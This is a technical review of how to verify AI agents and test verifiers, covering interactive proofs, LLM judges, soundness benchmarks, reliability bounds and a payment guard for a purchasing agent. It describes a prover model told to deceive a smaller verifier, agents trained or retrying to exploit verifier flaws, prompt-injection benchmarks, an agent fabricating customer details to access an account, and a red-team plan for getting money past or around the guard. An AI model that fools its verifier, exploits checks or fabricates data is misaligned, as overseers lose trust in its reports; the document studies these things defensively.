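Code can carry out the checks while a model chooses some of the questions. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for a verifier that makes a random check with fixed probability λ in each round and otherwise lets the model follow up whatever looks suspicious. If the random check exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, the claim passes each round with probability at most *q* = 1 − λρ. This holds even if the model's questions never find anything, though they may expose errors sooner. With Freivalds' test in half the rounds, *q* is 0.75, and 11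 passed rounds bring the soundness error below 5%. The bound requires that the system being checked cannot tell which kind of question it is answering until it has answered.

### Language models checking each other

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a system without such a bound. One language model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. Sedoc and colleagues state that formal soundness doesn't transfer to this setting. They treat it as a sign of reliability when the second model accepts an answer that hasn't changed.

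Zhang and colleagues sorted these results by whether the prover's initial answer was right. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the test on Humanity's Last Exam used 513 harder questions from many fields. The table counts initial answers that the verifier accepted unchanged.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
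| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

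The same two Claude models were used with both sets of questions. On the harder set, the false-accept rate doubled, and the verifier accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues attribute the failure to the verifier judging answers beyond its own knowledge. The exact rates are dated because stronger models have since replaced these, but a rate measured on one set of questions would still be a weak guide to the rate on another.

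In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer to each question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, or 6%. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Haiku thus seems to have accepted deliberate falsehoods less often than honest mistakes, which it accepted 15% of the time. The comparison is probably misleading, because honest mistakes occur mostly on questions that are hard for the prover, and so probably for the verifier too. The deceptive prover defended wrong answers to all 198 questions, including the easy ones. Two sets of instructions also cover only a small part of the possible strategies, and a prover trained over thousands of attempts to get past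 Haiku might do much better.

### Training the prover or the verifier

The effect of training on soundness depends on whether the prover or the verifier is trained. *Self-Proving Models*, by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, trains only the prover. As Zhang and colleagues describe the method, people specify a fixed verifier by hand, and a model learns to give answers together with proofs that convince the verifier. Soundness holds against every prover, so bad training makes the verifier reject more correct answers but doesn't change its soundness error. Only the rate at which the trained model convinces the verifier is an average over a distribution of inputs.

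In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) consider tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, such as checking that a program does what an English description asks. They train a verifier and a prover as players in a game. The verifier commits to a strategy for questioning the prover and deciding whether to accept, and the prover then chooses its own best strategy in response. The verifier's loss is its probability of error on the worst possible input, counting both false accepts and false rejects. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, provided the task has a valid proof system at all, a prover and verifier form a valid interactive proof if and only if they are at an approximate equilibrium of this game.

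The theorem defines a target for training but does not guarantee that training reaches it. Training usually minimises the average error on a finite set of examples, while the theorem depends on the worst-case error over all inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day show that a low average is enough under two conditions. The worst-case error on the examples must be close to the worst-case error over all inputs, and the verifier with the lowest average error must also do nearly as well as possible on the worst example. Neither condition always holds. Confirming that a trained prover and verifier are at the equilibrium would also require showing that no other prover could do better against that verifier.

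In Hammond and Adam-Day's main experiment, the verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the provers were copies of GPT-4o. The verifier had to tell correct Python programs from copies with a subtle bug, which typically differed by about seven characters. The best protocols raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. This reveals consistent mistakes that an average would hide, but only on the chosen programs and against the provers they trained. They warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. Another drawback is that the training rewards the prover in part for misleading the verifier.

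### Proving a claim about a judge's average score

Interactive proofs can also check a claim about an error rate. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider an auditor who doesn't trust a model's owner and wants to check the owner's claims with little work. Suppose the owner claims that 99% of the model's replies are safe, but the true figure is 89%. In the simplest protocol, the auditor draws 1,000 prompts, the owner reports a safety verdict for each reply, and the auditor rechecks a few of the verdicts at random. To report that 99% are safe, the owner has to falsify roughly 100 verdicts. Each recheck then has about a 10% chance of exposing a false one, so an auditor who evaluates 29 replies instead of all 1,000 will catch at least one about 95% of the time.

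If each side uses its own learned judge, some verdicts will differ even when the owner is honest. If the judges disagree on 1% of replies, 29 rechecks would produce at least one mismatch about a quarter of the time. Couteau and colleagues designed a protocol that tolerates such disagreement. It works if the gap between the claims the auditor should accept and those it should reject is more than twice the average disagreement between the judges. At 1% disagreement, the protocol is not guaranteed to separate figures less than two percentage points apart.

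The guarantee holds against any strategy by the owner, but it applies to the average score that the auditor's judge would give. If that judge consistently mistakes a certain kind of harmful reply for a safe one, the score will be too high and the protocol will still certify it.

The protocol of Chen and colleagues has a similar limit. It uses an efficient algorithm to check long computations that occasionally need a human judgement, and the algorithm needs only a few of these judgements to catch a wrong result. But the protocol treats the judgements as correct by definition. If a learned model supplied them, the protocol would guarantee only that the result follows from the model's answers, not that those answers are right.

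### Inheriting a guarantee

A learned verifier can inherit soundness from an exact check if it accepts only what passes that check. Suppose the purchasing agent's guard accepts a payment only if the check on the running total *T* passes and a language model classifies the invoice as plausible. The guard is sound for the $1,000 limit because the model can only add rejections. If the guard instead accepted payments that passed either test, one mistake by the model could let spending exceed the limit.

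A model can also supply evidence that code then checks. Suppose the company wants to pay only for goods it has received. A model could find the delivery record that matches each invoice, and code could compare the supplier and price with the record and then mark the record as paid. If the model picks the wrong record, either the code rejects the payment or the company pays the right price for another delivery that it has received but not yet paid for. The model's mistakes therefore can't make the company pay for goods it hasn't received, as long as the delivery records are right.

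For an invoice from a consultant, there may be no such record. A model can judge whether the advice was worth the fee, but no exact check can confirm its verdict. The company then has only its error rate on past invoices to rely on. That rate may rise if consultants learn what the model accepts, or if the agent keeps revising a rejected request until the model approves it.

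## How can soundness be tested?

No proof covers a learned judge, and the proof about the purchasing agent's guard relies on assumptions about the bank's behaviour, so the company has to test both the judge and the guard. Tests cannot prove a verifier sound, however many violations it correctly rejects, because a single false accept would make it unsound. If the verifier makes no false accepts in a set of tests, this can only put an upper bound on its false-accept rate, and only for the kind of violation tested.

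### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a tester plants *n* violations, each drawn independently from the same distribution, and the verifier rejects them all. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts a violation from that distribution. The probability of *n* rejections in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

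(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. With 300 clean rejections the limit is about 1%, and with 30,000 it is about 0.01%.

Running 30,000 tests takes little compute for a guard made of ordinary code but may take a lot for a learned judge. At 65 model calls per run, the Universal Verifier would make almost 2 million calls to judge 30,000 runs.

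A single false accept among 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If an engineer then repairs the verifier and runs the same 300 tests again, a clean result doesn't bring the limit back to 1%. The engineer made the repair with those cases in mind, so the tester needs a fresh sample.

Ordinary runs rarely contain enough violations to test soundness, so it is usually easier to plant them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that only 8 of 60 runs by the agent OpenClaw contained a policy violation. At that rate, a tester would have to label about 2,250 runs to collect 300 violations.

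### When the limit is wrong

Only independent cases count in the formula. Suppose a tester writes ten templates for bad payments and makes 30 variants of each. If the guard treats all the variants of a template alike, the tester has ten independent results, not 300, and the limit is 26%.

Wrong labels can do more damage, especially if the labeller and the verifier miss the same violations. Suppose a batch of runs contains 320 violations, and a human labeller misses 20 that the verifier also accepts. The verifier rejects all 300 labelled violations, which suggests a false-accept rate of at most 1%, but the true rate is 20/320, or about 6%. Labelling more runs in the same way would not reveal the error.

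The limit also applies only to violations like those in the sample. Several recent benchmarks are therefore designed to cover many kinds. *AgentDrift* (2026) contains 12,536 sequences of tool calls from five domains, with a label for each step. In many of them, an attacker's instructions are hidden in material that the agent retrieves. Some agents follow these instructions, while others read them but resist. The benchmark also includes ordinary runs and some with legitimate content that resembles an attack. A monitor that rejected every run containing suspicious text might catch all the successful attacks, but it would also reject the runs in which the agent resisted.

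Other test sets are much smaller. *VIGIL* (2026) compares run-time guards on 152 runs, of which 72 violate a policy. Even if those 72 were an independent sample, a guard that caught all of them would have an upper confidence limit of about 4% on its miss rate.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) introduces a set of 60 violations and 60 safe cases in which the agent cannot read the facts that determine whether the case is a violation. Three annotators reviewed each case, and at least two had to agree before it entered the set. The paper presents the cases as unit tests rather than a statistical sample. A failure would point to one of eight specific weaknesses, but a clean result would not support a limit of 5%.

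### Five ways to look for false accepts

| Method | What the tester does | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted violations | Builds cases that break the specification by design | Known kinds of violation, with a limit on their rate | Kinds nobody thought of |
| Mutation | Makes small changes to a correct run, proof or program | Missing comparisons and conditions | Faults that need several coordinated changes |
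| Comparison | Gives the same cases to independently written verifiers | A mistake in one of them, even without labels | Mistakes they share |
| Fuzzing | Generates large numbers of random inputs | Crashes, odd values and unusual orders of events | Faults with a rare trigger |
| Directed search | Tries to get a violation accepted and learns from each failure | Rare or elaborate exploits | Anything the searcher doesn't try |

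A mutated case may still satisfy the specification, so the tester must check each one against it. For example, changing a payment from $400 to $350 leaves it within the rule. Testers can also mutate the verifier. If they delete one of its conditions and every test still passes, the test set has a gap. The validation gates in Moon and Varshney's pipeline apply a similar method to specifications.

Fuzzing can easily miss a bug that few inputs trigger. If a guard wrongly accepts one payee name in a million, 30,000 random names have about a 3% chance of including one. Random inputs are more useful if the tester can check intermediate results as well as verdicts. For example, ACT, a tool in the 2026 contest for neural-network verifiers, runs a network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs lie within the bounds ACT has calculated. An output outside those bounds shows that they are wrong,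 even if the final verdict is right.

### Counterexamples hidden in neural networks

Neural-network verifiers show how several of these methods perform in practice. They usually try to prove that a network gives the same classification for every input within a small distance of a given one. If a verifier reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, it is hard to know whether the result is correct. In the 2023 contest, the tool Marabou reported that it had verified every instance of one benchmark. No other entrant found a counterexample to any of them, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

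In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made networks whose counterexamples they already knew. For each of 26 small networks, they chose ten random inputs and, for each input, a point near the limit of the permitted distance from it. They trained the network to misclassify these points by a narrow margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then attacked each network from 1,000 random starting points, with 5,000 steps each, and with a second family of attacks. They kept the 206 counterexamples that no attack had found. They also included 260 ordinary instances so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

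The benchmark exposed false accepts in three well-known verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 contest, accepted 10 of the 206 bad instances with one of its two search strategies. NeuralSAT accepted the same ten. Both used a library that calculated wrong bounds for some layers that average neighbouring values. The library treated the averaging window as always moving by its own width, and gave no warning when it moved by a different amount. A tester who compared only these two verifiers would have seen no disagreement. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 29 bad instances, and the exact cause is still unknown.

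The ten false accepts also show how much dependence matters, because they all came from two networks with averaging layers. α,β-CROWN accepted none of the 186 bad instances in networks without such layers. If Zhou and colleagues had tested only those networks, the formula would have given a limit of 1.6%, even though the tool accepted all nine counterexamples in one of the four networks left out.

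A clean result can also mean that the verifier gave no answer. On the 36 bad instances from networks with a single convolutional layer, α,β-CROWN neither reported a proof nor found the counterexample within 100 seconds. A missing answer does no harm in use if people treat it as a rejection, but it is weaker evidence of soundness than a correct rejection, because the tool might have wrongly accepted some of these instances with more time.

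Zhou and colleagues measured the benchmark's sensitivity by planting bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Both tools split a hard problem into many smaller ones, and one of the bugs made them discard a random share of these. On the four networks tested, the benchmark did not expose this bug until the share reached 38% to 45%. Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the benchmark works. The results support that claim for large bugs, but a verifier that skipped a third of the smaller problems could still have passed.

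The contest has since adopted versions of SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in that year's version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably meant a bug. The 2026 contest also used SAT ReLU, which encodes 100 logical formulas as neural networks, half of which have a solution. The property fails exactly when its formula has a solution, so the benchmark can expose both false accepts and false rejects.

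The scoring discourages guesses. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, so a guess gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply the counterexample, and the organisers ran the network on it.

Even this check can be ambiguous, because computers round numbers. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample that missed the output condition by up to 0.0001 still earned points, but the organisers no longer used it to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof. They eventually want to require tools to supply proofs that others can check. The verdict on a difficult instance would then depend less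 on whether anyone can find a counterexample.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, which Joachim Breitner launched in January 2026, is a public test that gives the same exported proofs to many Lean proof checkers. A month later, Breitner (2026) reported in *Lean Kernel Arena* that writing the tests had helped to uncover faults in two independent checkers.

Many of the invalid proofs are based on past mistakes in checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes one that the checker nanoda used to accept. An exported proof includes rules for calculating with each data type, and a checker should derive these rules itself and compare them with the ones in the file. Nanoda instead compared the file's rules with themselves, so they always matched. The test supplies a false rule for the natural numbers and derives a contradiction from it. A payment guard would make the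 equivalent mistake if it compared the account number on an invoice with itself.

Lean Kernel Arena scores invalid and valid proofs separately. A checker may decline a proof that uses a feature it doesn't support, and a crash or timeout also counts as declining. Declined tests do not count as mistakes. The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, then by their speed on Mathlib, and finally by how few tests they decline. The table shows some results from late November 2026.

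| Checker | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 |
| Nanoda | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 |
| Con-leche | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 |
| Lean4Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 |
| Nanoclo | 95 / 2 / 0 | 149 / 1 / 0 |
| Canonical-min | 36 / 2 / 59 | 42 / 64 / 44 |

Separating refusals from mistakes is fair to a checker such as con-leche, which supports only part of Lean. But the number of false accepts means little without the number of refusals. Nanoclo and canonical-min each accepted two invalid proofs, but canonical-min gave a verdict on only 38 of the 97. Under the ranking rules, a checker that declined every test would rank above Lean4Lean, which made seven false rejects.

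Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted no invalid proof. The other nine accepted between one and six each, and six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof. Some of these entries are versions of the same program, so these counts are not a fair estimate of how often independent checkers fail together.

The official kernel's 97 correct rejections don't support a limit of 3%, because the tests are not a random sample and developers can download them and correct their checkers until they pass. The tests are mainly useful for preventing old mistakes from returning. The collection has grown from 49 invalid proofs in June to 97 in November. It also has 30 corner cases with no expected verdict, because Breitner had little to use as a specification beyond the official kernel's behaviour.

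The Arena deliberately tests only the checking of exported proofs. The string-function flaw that Trail of Bits found was outside the kernel, so a perfect Arena score would not have ruled it out.

### Searching for a false accept

A directed search can find a mistake that random tests would almost never reach. Breitner promised a drink to anyone who found a hole in a small kernel he had written, because each hole would reveal a missing test. AI models now do some of this searching. Anthony Wang used one, Aristotle, to find one of the Arena's invalid proofs, which exploits an incorrect check for whether a type is a proposition.

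In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False, a statement that no sound checker should accept without extra assumptions. The search found seven in the proof assistant Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. This does not show that Lean's kernel was safer, because the two searches were not equal. Rocq's kernel has more features that could contain bugs. For instance, it handles modules and checks whether recursive functions terminate, whereas Lean translates such functions into simpler forms before they reach the kernel. Within months, people using other AI models had found soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel too.

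A random sample with no false accepts puts a limit on the false-accept rate. A failed search does not, because its attempts are not independent and its result depends on the searcher's skill, effort and choice of targets. SoundnessBench contains 206 counterexamples that a strong search missed, even though the people searching knew the counterexamples existed. A report of a failed search should therefore state who or what searched, for how long, and with what access to the verifier's code.

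### A test plan for the purchasing agent

To test the $1,000 guard, an engineer can replace the model with a script that proposes payments, and the bank with a program that can delay orders, repeat them or lose confirmations. The simulated bank records every payment it makes. A test fails if this record shows a payment to an unapproved payee or more than $1,000 leaving in one day. The engineer should not use the guard's own total *T* to decide whether a test fails, because an error in *T* would then hide the violation it caused.

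| Violation | Sequence | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | A payment to a name one letter different from a supplier's | The guard matches names loosely |
| Split spending | Three payments of $400 | The guard checks each payment alone |
| Negative amount | A proposal for −$5,000, then six payments of $1,000 | The guard subtracts money that never came back |
| Simultaneous proposals | Two proposals for $400 at once, when $600 has already gone out | The guard tests both before adding either |
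| Lost confirmation | A $600 order that the software sends twice and the bank carries out twice | The guard counts the order once |
| Midnight | $600 approved at 23:59 but paid at 00:01, then another $600 that day | The guard assigns the first payment to the wrong day |

Only the first violation is visible in a single call. For each kind of violation, a generator should vary the payees, amounts, timing and number of payments. For the second kind, for example, it could draw between 2 and 20 amounts that are each within the limit but together exceed it.

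If the guard stops all 300 independent cases of one kind, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for that kind is about 1%. To have 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% for all six kinds at once, the engineer needs 477 cases of each kind, or 2,862 in total, with no misses. Each kind needs more cases because any of the six could produce a misleading clean result. Pooling all the cases would give a limit of about 0.1% for the mixture, but the miss rate for one kind could still be several times higher.

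The plan also needs payments that the guard must accept, to catch false rejects. Payments of $400 and $600 on one day should both go through. The rule also permits paying Monday's $400 invoice again on Tuesday, so that payment should go through too.

The engineer can check the tests by breaking the guard on purpose. One version might leave out the step that adds a payment to *T*, and another might never reset *T* at midnight. A third might require the new total to be less than $1,000 instead of at most $1,000. This last version is still sound, so only a test that expects acceptance, such as the one with $400 and $600, can catch it.

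A second programmer could write a separate check that recalculates each day's total from the bank's record. Running it on real days as well as simulated ones would reveal situations the generator never produces.

Finally, the company can give a capable model the guard's source code and access to the simulated bank, and tell it to get $1,001 out in a day. The model should also try to reach the bank without going through the guard, because tests that send every payment to the guard cannot detect a route around it. Any successful attack becomes a permanent test. After the flaw is repaired, the engineer draws a new random sample and recalculates the limits.

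## How much safer does an imperfect verifier make the whole system?

Suppose the company has finished its proofs and tests and still sees a 1% chance that the guard on the purchasing agent has a flaw. Without the guard, the agent would make a forbidden payment in about one task in 1,000. Multiplying the two numbers gives a rate of one forbidden payment in 100,000 tasks, but whether that rate is right depends on what the 1% means and on whether the agent's failures are related to the guard's flaws.

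Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out when the multiplication is valid. They started from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two separate systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and it was required only to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, and simple enough that engineers might claim it has no design faults. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own, so a shutdown fails only if both systems fail.

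### The product bound

A *demand* is an occasion on which the system has to get something right, such as one payment task. Let *p* be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let *q* be the probability that the verifier is *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. A perfect verifier catches every failure of the main system, so

P(whole system fails) ≤ P(main system fails and verifier is imperfect)
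= P(main system fails, given that the verifier is imperfect) × *q*
= *p* × *q*.

The result is an inequality because an imperfect verifier may still catch this particular failure. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which it catches nothing. Replacing the conditional probability with *p* requires independence, meaning that the main system is equally likely to fail on this demand whether or not the verifier has a flaw. With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, the bound is 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

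This is an average over the guards that the company's engineers might have built. There is a 99% chance that the actual guard never lets a forbidden payment through, but in the remaining 1% of cases it could let through every one the agent drafts, about 1,000 in a million tasks. The chance that any forbidden payment ever gets through is therefore at most 1%, however long the agent works.

### Why not multiply two failure rates?

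Suppose the verifier is a language model, and it and the agent each misjudge one invoice in 1,000. Suppose also that all their mistakes are on forged invoices, which make up 1% of the total, so each misjudges 10% of the forgeries. Even if their mistakes on forgeries are independent, both misjudge the same invoice in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or one in 10,000. Multiplying their overall error rates would give one in a million, which is a hundred times too low.

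In general, the probability that the learned system and its verifier both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the same demands tend to be difficult for both. Engineers seldom know this covariance. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments showing that engineers cannot assume separately developed programs fail independently.

Imperfection avoids this problem because it is a property of the whole verifier and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. But any flaw makes a verifier imperfect, however rarely it matters. A learned judge almost certainly makes a mistake on some input, so its *q* is close to 1 and the bound is little better than *p*, even if the judge catches most failures. The bound is useful for a verifier that is simple enough to prove correct. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *q* between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for such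 software, but if the final tests or proofs reveal a single fault, they require engineers to abandon the claim of perfection and replace the whole verifier.

Clean tests alone cannot establish perfection, because a verifier that fails once in a billion demands would almost certainly pass them too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore relax the requirement. They call a verifier *quasi-perfect* if its failure rate is at most some small number ε, and let *q* be the probability that it is not quasi-perfect. The bound becomes

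ε(1 − *q*) + *pq*.

For a reactor with about two demands a year for 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 0.0001, which gives 99% confidence of no failure in the plant's lifetime. With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, this ε would raise the bound from 0.00001 to about 0.00011. Quasi-perfection is easier to support by testing than perfection, but the bound stays close to *pq* only if ε is well below *pq*.

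### What an assessor doesn't know

A safety assessor has to estimate *p* and *q*, and the same doubt can affect both estimates. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood or misunderstood the payment rule. If they understood it, *p* is 0.0001 and *q* is 0.001. If they misunderstood it, *p* is 0.0019 and *q* is 0.019. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is about 0.000018, 80% more than the product of the averages.

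Littlewood and Rushby argue that this kind of dependence can come only from causes common to both parts, such as a shared sensor or a misread requirement. They propose giving those causes a probability *C* of their own and assuming that the whole system fails whenever one of them is present. The bound is then

*C* + (1 − *C*)*pq*.

With *C* = 0.00001 and the earlier values of *p* and *q*, the bound is about 0.00002. Reducing *p* and *q* to 0.0001 each would make their product one in 100 million, but the bound would still be slightly above *C*.

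Littlewood and Rushby describe a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that requires no assumption about how an assessor's beliefs about *p* and *q* are related. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p* is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that *q* is below 0.0001 can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to at most 15%.

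### When the agent looks for the flaw

Littlewood and Rushby's proof assumes that the main system's failures are unrelated to the verifier's flaws. That is reasonable for a reactor, which doesn't respond to flaws in its shutdown system, but an AI agent may respond to flaws in its verifier. What follows is an inference from their proof, not a result they state.

Suppose the company trains the agent with a reward for every payment the guard accepts. If the guard is flawed, this training can teach the agent to get forbidden payments accepted, which could not happen with a perfect guard. Let *p*₁ be the agent's failure probability after training against the flawed guard. The probability that a forbidden payment gets through is then at most *p*₁*q*, whatever *p* was before training. If *p*₁ is 0.5, this bound is 0.005, which is 500 times the original bound.

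The same thing can happen without training if the agent revises its proposal after each rejection, or if someone directs a model to search for a gap. Two Lean checkers accepted the same false proof in July 2026 for this reason.

Measuring *p* again after training helps only if the test can detect violations that the guard misses. A test that relies on the guard's verdicts would count each successful exploit as a correct payment. If an independent test finds that *p* has risen to 0.5, the increase is evidence of a flaw in the guard, so the assessor can no longer use 0.01 for *q*.

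In the worst case *p*₁ is 1, and the bound rises from *pq* to *q*. There is still a 99% chance that the guard has no flaw for a search to find, in which case no forbidden payment ever gets through. But reducing *q* is now the only way to improve the bound, because good behaviour on ordinary tasks no longer affects it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

For a verifier with known flaws, such as a learned judge or a set of software tests, the relevant number is its false-accept rate. Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts at a task are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 20 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so 20/24 or 83% of accepted outputs are correct. If the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the share is still 83%, because each attempt has the same chances. But the system is then more likely to produce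 an output, so its chance of returning a wrong answer rises from 4% with one attempt to about 16% with up to ten.

If the agent can't solve a task, every attempt it submits is wrong. A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong attempts will accept at least one of *n* with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give the same figures and point out that they assume independent errors. Without that assumption, the probability for 20 attempts can be anywhere from 5%, the same as for one attempt, if the verifier always accepts either all of them or none, to 100% if it never accepts more than one.

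Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, so the accuracy of accepted answers falls as the agent makes more attempts. Suppose the agent's attempts are correct 80% of the time on 50 tasks and never on another 50, and the verifier again accepts 5% of wrong answers. After one attempt at each task, it has accepted about 40 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, so 93% are correct. After up to 50 attempts at each task, it has accepted about 49 correct answers and 47 wrong ones. The agent solved the easy tasks early, so nearly all the later attempts went into tasks it could not solve, where any answer the verifier accepted was wrong.

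Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in models of that time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On one coding benchmark, each model wrote at least 200 programs per task. The benchmark's short test suites served as the verifier, and much longer suites showed which of the accepted programs were wrong. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For some, this share was so high that even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

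Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. In the example with 100 tasks, a second attempt would add 7.6 correct answers and about 2.5 wrong ones. The penalty for the wrong answers would be about 10, so the agent should stop after one attempt. For some models, such as Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly and more attempts were worthwhile.

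The same arithmetic applies to newer models. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time. When Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the verifier and chose among the five attempts, the success rate rose to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so the imperfect one delivered a little over a third of the possible gain. On 5.6% of tasks, a correct attempt was available but was not chosen. On the other 7.9%, all five attempts were wrong, so a verifier that only chooses among them could not help.

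Stroebl and colleagues also warn that training a model on an imperfect verifier's verdicts may teach it to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. In the arithmetic above, the false-accept rate stays at 5%, but training could raise it by teaching the model to produce the kinds of wrong answer that pass.

### A guarantee that survives selection

Wan and colleagues show what a verifier needs if its guarantee is to hold for every possible agent. Instead of judging proposals one at a time, it works out the set of all actions that it would permit, without using the agent's proposal. The agent may then choose any action in the set, and a fallback takes over if it proposes something else, as in a Simplex system. Wan and colleagues prove that

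the highest probability with which any agent can get a bad action carried out = the probability that the set contains at least one bad action.

An agent that knows everything about the verifier and the world can pick a bad action whenever the verifier accepts one, and no agent can if the verifier accepts none. A low error rate for each action is not enough to make the system safe, because the agent may choose the action on which the verifier is wrong.

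Over a whole run, the probability of a violation is at most the sum of these probabilities over all steps, plus η, the probability that the safety argument for the permitted actions and the fallback is wrong. For example, with 1,000 steps, a probability of one in a million at each step, and η = 0.0001, the bound is 0.0011. The bound stays the same if somebody retrains or replaces the agent halfway through, but it requires that the agent cannot bypass the verifier.

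The purchasing agent's guard already works this way. The permitted set contains every payment of at most 1,000 − *T* to an approved payee, where *T* is the total paid so far that day. If *T* and the list of approved payees are right, the set contains no forbidden payment, so all the remaining risk comes from errors in *T* or the list. A learned judge would have to be right about every possible proposal to give the same guarantee.

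### What blocking costs

Blocking an agent's bad actions doesn't by itself make the agent do the task properly. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *The Verifier Tax*, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer. They ran 2,970 episodes with two small open models. In some episodes, a second copy of the same model checked each proposed action against the company's rules and sent back any that broke them for revision. An episode counted as a safe success only if the agent completed the task and an audit found no violation.

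| Model and tasks | No verifier: all successes / safe successes (%) | Verifier with the rules: all successes / safe successes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

Dantas and colleagues summarise the study as showing that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left under 5% of tasks safely completed in most settings. Safe successes were even rarer without the verifier, and total success barely changed when it was added, so the low completion rate doesn't mean that the verifier made the agents useless. Its clearest drawback was extra computation, since the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

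The 94% is the share of rule-breaking proposals that the verifier intercepted for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, but the audit found invented customer or order details in 93.7% of that model's retail episodes. In one, a customer hesitated to give any identifying information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. Across all the episodes with a verifier, proposals went through only about 1.2 rounds of rejection per episode. If the verifier had caught 94% of everything the audit counted, far fewer episodes would have contained a violation. It probably missed most of the invented details, and the 94% describes a narrower class of violations.

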